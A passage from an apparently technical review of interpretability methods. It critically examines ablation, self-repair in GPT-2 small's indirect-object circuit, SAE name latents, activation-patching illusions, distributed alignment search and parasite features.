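| Mean projection | Part of speech, fine-grained | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Mean projection | Part of speech, coarse | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, which contradicts the original result for fine-grained parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP gives no evidence that BERT uses these two properties.

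The random control is partly responsible. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the directions that INLP finds overlap heavily. In the masked test, removing 900 of them for fine-grained parts of speech eliminated only 440 independent dimensions. Random directions rarely overlap this much, so removing 900 of them would eliminate all 768 dimensions. The two removals are therefore not comparable, even with the same number of directions.

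Mean projection avoids this problem because it removes so few directions. Removing random directions then does almost no harm, so the clear harm from targeted removal is better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linearly readable information about a property, gave the same pattern with smaller losses. But both methods can also remove correlated information. For example, if nouns are capitalized more often than other words, their average activation will also reflect capitalization.

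Researchers can also change a property's encoded value instead of deleting it, as *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) does. They can then predict how the output should change, and general damage from the intervention is unlikely to produce exactly that change.

### Removing too little

A property that the network needs can look unused if researchers remove too few directions. Many remove only the direction that a probe found. Jiang did this in networks trained to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones was even or odd. In a small Mamba network, which keeps a running state instead of using attention, a new probe read the answer with 98.8% accuracy after the removal, compared with 98.7% before.

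In pretrained models too, removing many directions lowered accuracy much more than removing one. Ablating one direction in Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on the same task, lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points on average at any layer Jiang tested. Removing 256 directions with INLP eliminated 71% of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% for random directions. A fine-tuned Mamba model lost 89% with INLP and 1.3% with random directions. These losses varied widely between training runs. In most runs a new probe could still read some of the information, so removing all of it might lower accuracy further.

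In one run of the small Mamba network, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, close to chance, but the network still solved the task. The network may not have needed the information at that layer, or it may have kept it in a form that linear probes cannot read.

Jiang recommends training a new probe after every ablation. If the new probe can still detect the property, the ablation did not remove it, so the size of any drop in the network's performance does not show whether the network needs that property.

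A network may also use only part of what a probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a truth probe by ablating SAE latents in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating latents that mattered for both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers, while ablating sets of the same size that mattered only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random sets changed 1%.

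## Name features in GPT-2 that are selective but not necessary

Tiwari and colleagues removed latents from Gemma to judge which ones it uses, but this method can miss a latent that has a backup. The best-studied backups are for a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by current standards, but researchers know its parts unusually well.

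### The indirect object task

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and John is the subject. To get this right, a model has to find the name that has appeared only once.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. For this task, researchers usually report the logit difference:

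$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

A positive difference means the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

They traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, and "9.6" means head 6 in layer 9. Some heads in the circuit detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the last token, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". Three "name movers" (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, make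 the model less likely to output the name they attend to, which reduces its confidence.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had started copying the name, and the researchers called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat larger loss from the same removal, 0.28 out of 2.57, or 11%. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

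### Latents for single names

In *From Correlation to Cause*, a preprint that covers only GPT-2 small, independent researcher Munigety (2026) looked for latents that represent the answer to this task. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on layer 9, using only the activation at the last token of each sentence. The training data were 2,000 sentences from the task, built from 16 names, 7 places and 7 objects.

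Each name had at least one latent that fired strongly when the name was the indirect object (average activation 30 to 52) and weakly when it was the subject (0 to 7). The name appears in the sentence either way, so these latents do not just detect the word. But such latents were likely to form because the training sentences differed only in their names, places, objects and word order, which left the SAE little else to encode. An SAE trained on ordinary text might have no latent for "Mary as the recipient".

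Munigety ablated each of the ten most selective latents by subtracting its contribution at the last token. When the latent's name was the right answer, the logit difference fell by 0.67 on average, from a baseline of 3.77. The right name went from about 43 to about 22 times as likely as the wrong one.

Ablation had almost no effect on other sentences, which Munigety takes as evidence that the latents are specific. But this result was nearly guaranteed, because ablating a latent changes nothing on sentences where it is inactive. A better control would ablate other latents that are active on the same sentences as these. About 87 latents are active at a time, and ablating some of the others might also lower the logit difference by 0.67. The paper reports neither this control nor an ablation of random latents.

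Munigety then removed several latents at once:

| Latents removed | Average logit difference | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

The fifteen latents are clearly not necessary for the task. Munigety also concludes that the network has redundant pathways, but this experiment adds little evidence for that. The top ten latents belong to ten different names, and each sentence has only one right answer, so ablating all ten removes only about one relevant latent per sentence. If ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.67 for ten of the 16 names and doesn't change it for the rest, the average should fall by 0.42, which is close to the observed fall of 0.39. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, because the logit difference has to fall from 3.7 to below zero before an answer changes.

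The fifteen latents explain 31% of the variance in the activations, while the full SAE explains 99.7%. Munigety takes this as a sign that most of the activation's content is outside these fifteen. But most of the fifteen should be nearly inactive on any given sentence, so it is fairer to compare them with the single strongest latent on each sentence, which explains 25%. By that standard, 31% is a lot. A share of variance also does not measure how much the network uses a latent.

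The paper also claims that more selective latents have less causal effect, with a correlation of −0.56. This would go further than the result for class-selective image neurons, where selectivity predicted importance poorly. But the correlation is based on ten latents and has a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. It also depends heavily on the latents for Sid and Eve, whose selectivity ratios are 321 and 165, while most of the others are below 20. The rank correlation is weaker, at −0.41.

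The effects are also uncertain. For ablating the Sid latent, the paper reports an effect of 0.34 in one section and 0.85 in another, both times on the original kind of sentence. The later section gives new values for three of the ten latents, and using them changes the correlation to −0.07. The data are therefore too weak to show a positive or negative relationship between selectivity and causal effect.

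### New words, new names and new wording

Munigety tested the latents and the circuit on three kinds of changed sentences. To test the circuit, Munigety patched the output of head 9.9 from one sentence into another with different names and measured how much of the gap in logit difference this closed.

| Sentences | Logit difference, nothing removed | Share of gap closed by head 9.9 | Average drop from ablating a name latent |
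|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.73 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 3.47 | 1.07 | 0.79 |
| Names absent from the SAE's training data | 3.83 | not given | not given |
| Reworded | 3.22 | 0.96 | 0.42 |

New places and objects made little difference. With new names, three latents outside the top ten fired most strongly, and each responded to several names, such as one that responded to Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. This shows that the SAE had no latents for single names it was not trained on. It is not a test of whether the Mary latent is robust, because that latent should not fire when the answer is Anna.

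Firing and causal effect clearly diverged only on the reworded sentences, which had the form "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, it was John who handed a drink to". The ten latents still fired strongly, with average activations of 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 on the original sentences, but ablating them had less than half the effect overall. The drop in logit difference shrank from 0.85 to 0.08 for Sid, but only from 0.92 to 0.74 for Mary.

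The size of this gap is uncertain. The average effect on original sentences is 0.89 here but 0.67 in the earlier experiment, so rewording reduced the effect by between 37% and 53%, depending on which average is used as the baseline. The paper gives no error bars for these averages.

Munigety also tested the latents as detectors, and they separated the two groups of sentences perfectly, even after rewording. But the test was easy because the negative examples never contained the latent's name, so a latent that only detected the word "Mary" would have passed. Negative examples with Mary as the subject would have made the test harder.

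### Self-repair

Researchers speak of self-repair when later components compensate for an ablated one. To measure it, they compare two effects of the ablation. The direct effect of a component is what it adds to the correct token's logit by itself, with everything after it held at its normal value. The total effect is the change in the logit when later components can respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

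$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Suppose that a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. When they removed middle attention layers, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random units. But Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

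Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete. It varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss.

One way it happens is that other heads take over, as the backup name movers do. Another is that a later component stops opposing the ablated one. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the first also removes the second's response, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 work like this. When researchers replaced the input that these heads receive from the name movers, in *Copy Suppression* (2023), the heads no longer attended more to the right name than to the wrong one. (Munigety calls 10.7 a backup head, but in Wang and colleagues' circuit it is one of the two that push against the answer.)

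Normalisation also offsets part of an ablation's effect. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides its final activation vector by a number *S* proportional to the vector's length. Ablation tends to shorten the vector, which lowers *S* and so enlarges what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. It probably matters less for the indirect object task, which is measured by a logit difference. If *S* falls by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3, but a logit difference of 3.7 rises by less than 0.1.

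Self-repair may not require backups to switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied a component's signal in steps, from its normal value to its value on a contrasting prompt. For most of the units they tested, the backups' contribution changed along a straight line, rather than staying flat and then jumping, as it would if backups switched on only when the signal was lost. In GPT-2 small, this held for seven of the ten heads they could test, and in all seven the contribution rose as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation only releases an opposition that is already there. A milder form of this opposition occurs in newer models without any ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, though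 not in GPT-2.

This account may not cover every backup. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. Suppression by other heads fell towards zero, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect, while the net contribution of backup heads grew. But cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to selected backups did not reproduce this growth, so those backups must respond at least partly through other routes.

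Later components may also explain why Munigety's latents kept firing while their causal effect shrank. The direct effect of the Mary latent on the logit difference is approximately

$$\frac{a}{S}\;\mathbf{d} \cdot (\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{John}})$$

where *a* is its activation, **d** is its decoder direction, and the two vectors **u** are the model's output weights for the names. Rewording the sentence can change only *a* and *S*. Munigety puts the fall in activation at 10% to 20%, so the direct effect should have fallen by about as much, unless *S* changed a lot. The total effect fell by at least 37%. If these averages are accurate, much of the difference comes from later layers, which either compensated more on the reworded sentences or made less use of the latent. Measuring the direct effect would show how much of the gap they account for.

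### When an ablation has no effect

Gong and colleagues prove that, while the main component works, a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated alone. No score that uses only these measurements on the intact model can tell them apart. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues more generally that tests which change one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes.

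The remedy is to ablate a candidate twice, once with the main components in place and once with them removed, and measure how much its effect grows. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by this growth. A known backup ranked above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, so general damage alone does not explain the result.

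The same caution applies to a second study of latents on this task. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) searched a published SAE for latents that fire when GPT-2 small gets a sentence wrong. The best match, with a Cohen's *d* of 2.93, had the label "cryptographic keys". It fired almost only on sentences in which someone hands over "the keys", and the model failed on 93% of those. Ablating the latent did not improve accuracy, which went from 6.7% to 4.4% (from three correct answers in 45 to two).

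This shows that removing this one latent would not fix the errors. The model may still use what the latent represents, because at least nine other latents had a *d* above 2.6 and may carry the same information. The errors may also need little explanation, since the scoring counted any word other than the right name as a failure, and "the keys to" is often followed by "the".

Researchers can also change how they ablate. Rushing and Nanda recommend either not replacing activations with zero, which can change the length of the final vector considerably, or holding the normalisation fixed. Replacing an activation with its value on a different sentence keeps it closer to the network's normal activations. Ablating in steps, as Ahmad and colleagues do, shows whether later components respond steadily even when the total effect is small.

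The most useful experiment on Munigety's latents would remove all the latents that fire when Mary is the recipient, while holding the heads in layers 10 and 11 at their normal outputs. Those heads run after the point of ablation and can copy "Mary" again from the start of the sentence. If the logit difference fell much further than it did when the heads' outputs could change, self-repair was masking the latents' importance. If it still fell by only about 0.7, these latents carry only a small part of the answer. The SAE could be the reason, since *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that SAE latents controlled GPT-2 small less well on this task than features learned from labels.

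## Patching a direction can create the effect it is meant to find

Activation patching along a direction may change the output exactly as expected even though the network never uses that direction. Ablation can fail in the opposite way, by missing a unit that the network does use.

A network with three hidden units is enough to show this. It takes a number *x*, computes *h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0 and *h*₃ = *x*, and outputs

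$$y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals *x*, which the network gets from *h*₃. *h*₁ also equals *x* but has no effect on the output. Changing *h*₂ would strongly affect the output, but *h*₂ is 0 on every input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction like *h*₁ causally disconnected and one like *h*₂ dormant.

Let **h** be the hidden activation on *x*, and **h**′ the activation on another input *x*′. Patching from *x*′ into *x* along a direction **v** of length one gives

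$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

For **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the difference in brackets is (*x*′ − *x*)/√2, so the patch adds (*x*′ − *x*)/2 to each of the first two units:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \left(\frac{x + x'}{2},\; \frac{x' - x}{2},\; x\right) \qquad y = 2\cdot\frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$$

For example, with *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, the patch changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. Patching *h*₃ instead would give the same output.

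Patching *h*₁ alone has no effect because the output does not depend on it, and patching *h*₂ alone has no effect because it is 0 on both inputs. Patching along the combined direction changes the output because it takes the difference between the inputs from *h*₁ and adds part of it to *h*₂. Patching the whole plane, by copying the values of both units, gives (*x*′, 0, *x*) and leaves the output at *x*.

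### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

A search for large effects can find such a direction, even though nobody would choose it by hand. The most common search comes from causal abstraction, a theory for comparing a network with a simpler algorithm that has named variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for interpretability research, partly to guard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

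For the name task in GPT-2 small, the algorithm might work out whether the subject is the first or second of the two names, then output the other name. Its one internal variable is the subject's position. Researchers take two sentences, called the base and the source, and run the algorithm on the base with the variable set to its value on the source. They then run the network on the base, replacing the activations that supposedly hold the variable with those from the source run. The network counts as implementing the algorithm if its output matches the algorithm's for every pair of sentences. In practice, researchers report the share of pairs that match, called interchange intervention accuracy.

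A variable need not correspond to a single neuron. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore learns where to look:

1. Rotate the base and source activations into a new set of coordinates.
2. Replace the first coordinate of the base activation, or the first few, with those of the source.
3. Rotate back and let the network finish its computation.
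4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's output better matches the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

With one coordinate, this amounts to patching along a single learned direction. Training rewards only the right output after the patch, so in the toy network (1, 1, 0)/√2 would do as well as *h*₃.

### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find the direction in GPT-2 small that encodes which name came first. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced, heads in layers 7 and 8 write this signal and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 read it.

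Makelov and colleagues searched two places between these heads: the residual stream at the last token after layer 8, and the MLP of layer 8. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that follows attention. This one has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix turns their activations into 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. The matrix's null space, the set of directions it maps to zero, therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changing the activations along any of these directions has no effect on the output, as with *h*₁. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

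The main measure was the fractional decrease in the logit difference:

$$\text{decrease} = 1 - \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta}$$

A value of 0% means that the patch did nothing. A value above 100% means that the model, on average, scores the wrong name higher than the right one, which is the intended result. A second measure was how often the model gave the wrong name after the patch.

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
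|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP results resemble those from the toy network. Patching one direction removes almost half of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the direction's effect. That part also separates the two kinds of sentence much better than the rest of the direction. Overfitting to particular sentences probably doesn't explain these results, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training ones.

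The residual-stream direction behaves differently. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so "null space" in the last row means the part that the three name movers ignore. Removing that part has little effect. The patched direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that Wang and colleagues had identified write to the patched direction.

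As a null baseline, Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. They still found a direction in its activations, and patching it had an even stronger effect than patching the original. The success of such a patch therefore cannot show that the MLP has learned anything about the position of names.

### Editing facts

They found a similar pattern when they tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Patching a direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the direction's null-space part, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

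This may explain why ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where the fact is supposedly not stored, as Hase and colleagues observed in 2023. ROME makes a small edit to one MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35, this edit does nearly the same thing as an intervention along a single direction. Without its null-space part, that intervention barely raised the probability of the new fact. A ROME edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, so its success does not show that the layer stored the original fact.

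Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common. When one component writes a signal to the residual stream and a later one reads it, an MLP between them also receives the signal. The null space of the MLP's output matrix will therefore probably contain a direction that tracks the signal. That matrix can also write in almost any direction, so some pattern of neuron activations will imitate the signal. Combining this pattern with the null-space direction gives a direction that seems to carry the signal, whatever the MLP does.

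### Does using the null space make a direction unfaithful?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They start with *h*₃, the direction in the toy network that everyone accepts as real. The output depends on the hidden activation only through its component along (0, 2, 1), so everything at right angles to that vector is null space. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into

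$$(0, 0, 1) = \underbrace{(0, -0.4, 0.8)}_{\text{null space}} + \underbrace{(0, 0.4, 0.2)}_{\text{rest}}$$

Patching with only the second part keeps 20% of the original effect. With *x* = 1 and *x*′ = 5, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5. If losing most of the effect marks an illusion, *h*₃ is also an illusion. It loses more of its effect than (1, 1, 0)/√2, which keeps 40% by the same calculation.

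These figures depend on whether the remaining part is rescaled to length one before patching, as Makelov and colleagues do in their experiments. Wu and colleagues claim in a footnote that rescaling would make *h*₃ look even more illusory, but it makes *h*₃ look less illusory. In this network, both directions leave only a multiple of (0, 2, 1), and patching along that vector, rescaled to length one, always gives the output *x*′. The test therefore accepts both directions with rescaling and ranks them in the wrong order without it.

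Wu and colleagues' general argument does not depend on the toy network. The inputs determine how a layer's activations vary, and the next layer's weights determine its null space, so there is no reason for the directions of variation to be at right angles to the null space. A direction that captures how the activations vary will therefore usually have a null-space part, and using that part need not make an intervention unfaithful. They agree that the pattern Makelov and colleagues describe will be common, but they consider it a fact about the geometry of representations.

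They also argue that one network can implement the same function in several ways at once. For example, a program that computes *x* − *x* + *x* copies its input twice and cancels one copy. Similarly, the MLP in GPT-2 might contain two directions that both carry the position of the names but normally cancel each other. Patching one of them would then reveal a real signal that patching the whole layer hides.

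Makelov and colleagues had considered this possibility. They say they cannot rule it out for any single MLP, but they think it unlikely because it would have to hold for nearly every MLP between two communicating components. They also acknowledge that the labels in the toy network are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden space can make the "illusory" direction replace *h*₃. In a real transformer, however, a similar rotation would have to mix the activations of different components, such as an MLP and the residual stream.

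### Two meanings of "faithful"

Makelov and colleagues consider a direction faithful if it carries the information in an ordinary run of the model. Earlier components should write to it, later ones should read from it, and patching should work only for directions like this. They concede that nobody has a precise definition of the true explanation to check against.

Wu and colleagues consider an algorithm a faithful account of how the network behaves under the interventions tested if interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Lower accuracy gives less confidence. By this standard, the search that found the MLP direction failed, because the direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers. Wu and colleagues' own DAS runs gave about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so the two groups agree on where the information is.

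Wu and colleagues also criticise the decrease in logit difference as a measure. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half, but the model's answer stays the same. The criticism is fair in general, but GPT-2 small is far from that borderline case. It normally assigns the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference would reduce that to roughly 6 times. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer.

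Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction could pass by always producing the source's answer, so the experiment cannot show that the directions capture anything about facts in general.

Wu and colleagues are right that a null-space part does not make a direction illusory. The better evidence that the MLP direction is illusory comes from the patch of the whole MLP and from the random weights, because neither depends on how the direction is split. Their standard, interchange intervention accuracy, also has a weakness, since (1, 1, 0)/√2 scores perfectly on it in the toy network. It is a safeguard only if directions that the network does not use rarely score well.

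### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation as its alignment map, the function that turns activations into new coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated maps, and some researchers want to use them because networks may store some concepts nonlinearly.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm, given five conditions:

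- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions make the result plausible. If every input produces different activations, an invertible map can act as a lookup table that identifies the input, computes the variable's value and puts that value in a chosen coordinate. After the swap, its inverse can turn the new coordinates into an activation that leads to the required output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

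Sutter and colleagues tested how far this happens in practice, using small invertible neural networks as maps and measuring accuracy on data not used to train them. One test used the name task and Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, but the maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest. With randomly initialised models, accuracy was 100% at every size.

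In a second task, a small network is given two pairs of vectors and must decide whether the pairs agree, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With rotations, the variables for the two equalities became much harder to find in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the rotation result isn't clear evidence of where the network computes these variables. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

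The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Every kind of map failed for one algorithm, whose variable was an exact copy of the first vector, with accuracy staying around 50%. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small, because the network's activations seemed to contain the vector.

The map's complexity may still be informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached it only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Training therefore made the variable easier to find, even though a powerful enough map could always produce it. Researchers faced the same trade-off with probes, and Sutter and colleagues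 note that the debate about how powerful a probe should be was never settled.

### Parasite features

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out lookup tables of this kind, but not the trick in the toy network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this trick that combines two directions and does not need a null space. Activations for two classes of input, such as sentences about men and about women, lie on opposite sides of a gap along the *discriminative direction*. Moving an activation far enough along the *steering direction* reliably changes the output, for example from a singular to a plural verb. A parasite feature links the two directions, although the network does not.

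The network may use the discriminative direction for other tasks. For example, a model may use gender to choose between "he" and "she" but ignore it when choosing between "is" and "are". The steering direction may also be active on other inputs. Removing the null-space part would therefore not expose every parasite feature.

The link comes from how a linear map swaps a coordinate. If **h**_b and **h**_s are the base and source activations, the result is

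$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h}_b + \big(\mathbf{r}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b)\big)\,\mathbf{w}$$

The patch measures the difference between the activations along **r** and adds it along **w**. A rotation forces the two directions to be the same. Other invertible linear maps require only that **r**·**w** = 1. Suppose that the discriminative direction **p** and the steering direction **q** are at right angles. The map can then measure along **r** = **p** and write along

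$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{p} + \lambda\mathbf{q}$$

for any number λ, so it can amplify a small difference in gender into a large push on the verb.

The theorem shows that this always works if each class is narrow compared with the gap between the classes, and if ordinary activations are not too close to the steering threshold. Under these conditions, some λ is large enough for a difference between the classes to push any activation across the threshold, but small enough that differences within a class do not. Some linear map then makes the network appear to compute the first property and use it to control the second, even if the two are unrelated. A second theorem shows the same for rotations under stricter conditions. Because a rotation cannot amplify the gap between the classes, that gap must already be large compared with how far activations normally extend along the steering direction.

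### Gender that controls verb number

To test this, Sutter and colleagues invented a false rule of English in which masculine subjects take a singular verb ("The man next to the counter is") and feminine subjects take a plural one ("The woman next to the counter are"). A competent model should not follow this rule, so no part of it should behave like the rule's variable.

They used a map only slightly more flexible than the one in DAS. It rotates the activation, applies an invertible linear function to the first two coordinates and leaves the rest unchanged. The patch then swaps the first coordinate. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others. In Pythia-1b, swapping that coordinate between sentences about men and women strongly affected the verb. Plain rotations also affected it, but less consistently.

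They repeated the experiment in two other models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the new map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17 in the best layer, compared with about 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of about 12. Ordinary DAS may therefore find parasite features too, though Sutter and colleagues leave open whether it did in GPT-2 medium.

They also tested sentences like "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". They trained a map in Llama-3.1-8B to treat food as negative and entertainment as positive, regardless of the adjectives. On sentences whose words had not appeared in training, swapping the topic made the intended sentiment about 37 times as likely relative to the other.

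Makelov and colleagues had recommended searching in the residual stream, because a signal can bypass an MLP but not the residual stream. The maps for gender and verb number worked on the residual stream, so this precaution does not protect against parasite features.

### The carried one in addition

Few researchers would believe that gender controls verb number, but a parasite feature is more likely to mislead them when it supports a plausible hypothesis. For example, people adding 27 and 64 carry a one from the ones column to the tens column. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for methods that locate variables such as this carried one, proposes that a language model may do the same.

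If the model stores the carry as a variable, patching that variable from "18 and 11", which needs no carry, into "27 and 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier tests using rotations had not found such a variable in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model gets over 99% of these sums right. Patching with the more flexible map produced the change, with the best result at layer 20. On its own, this would look as if the map had found a carry variable that rotations had missed.

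Sutter and colleagues then trained maps to make the same carry signal change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9. No method of addition requires the answer to change by 7 when the ones column produces a carry, yet each map worked at least 96.6% of the time. These results serve as a null baseline. Since a map can be trained to connect the carry to these other changes, a map that connects it to a change of 10 is no evidence that the model does so.

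They also ablated the two dimensions that the map had found, by removing that plane from the activation at layer 20:

| Ablation | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 99.1% |
| The plane found by the map | 98.8% |
| Random planes (10 trials) | 99.12% ± 0.13 |

This is good evidence that the model does not need the plane. Adding two random digits produces a carry 45% of the time, so a model that had lost the carry should get far more than 1.2% of the answers wrong. The plane may still contribute a little, because the 98.8% accuracy is below the range for random planes. If 0.13 is a standard deviation, the result is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average for random planes.

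The ablation does not show that the plane is unused, since later components may compensate through self-repair, as the paper acknowledges. Other directions may carry the same information. Jiang recommends training a new probe after the ablation, which could reveal them. The result also does not show that Llama has no carry variable. Sutter and colleagues note that the model might represent it nonlinearly, in which case a linear map would not find it.

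### What the plane looks like

The map has only two adjustable coordinates, so researchers can plot the effects of interventions across the plane. For each point, Sutter and colleagues took a random test prompt, moved its activation to that point and recorded how the output changed. They also marked where the prompts' activations lie without intervention.

In the plots for gender and for the carry, the two classes differ along one diagonal, and the output changes along the other. Suppose that sums with a carry lie at (−1, 1) and sums without one at (1, −1). If we take a sum with a carry and replace its first coordinate with that of a sum without one, it moves to (1, 1), where no ordinary sum lies. If the answer falls as the total of the two coordinates rises, this swap can lower the answer by 10, as the hypothesis predicts. The reverse swap moves a sum without a carry to (−1, −1) and can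 raise the answer by 10.

Copying both coordinates would instead move the activation from (−1, 1) to (1, −1), where ordinary sums without a carry lie. The plots show no change in output around either class, so this patch should do nothing. Similarly, patching both *h*₁ and *h*₂ in the toy network did nothing, and patching the whole MLP in GPT-2 small did not help. If patching a single coordinate changes the output but patching the whole plane does not, the effect depends on a combination of values that neither input produces.

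For comparison, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on a rule that English does have: "key" takes "is" and "keys" takes "are". At layer 2 of Pythia-1b, singular prompts already lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural prompts in the region that produces plural ones. Moving a singular prompt to the position of a plural one, or the reverse, therefore changes the verb, as expected if the model uses the feature in its normal computation.

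Sutter and colleagues emphasise that the two directions are at right angles in the parasitic plots but not in the genuine one. The angle is weaker evidence than the position of the prompts, because a linear map can stretch the plane and change its angles without moving any prompt from one output region to another. The comparison also includes only one genuine feature, with an unusually simple rule, so it does not show how often a genuine feature with a more complicated effect would look parasitic.

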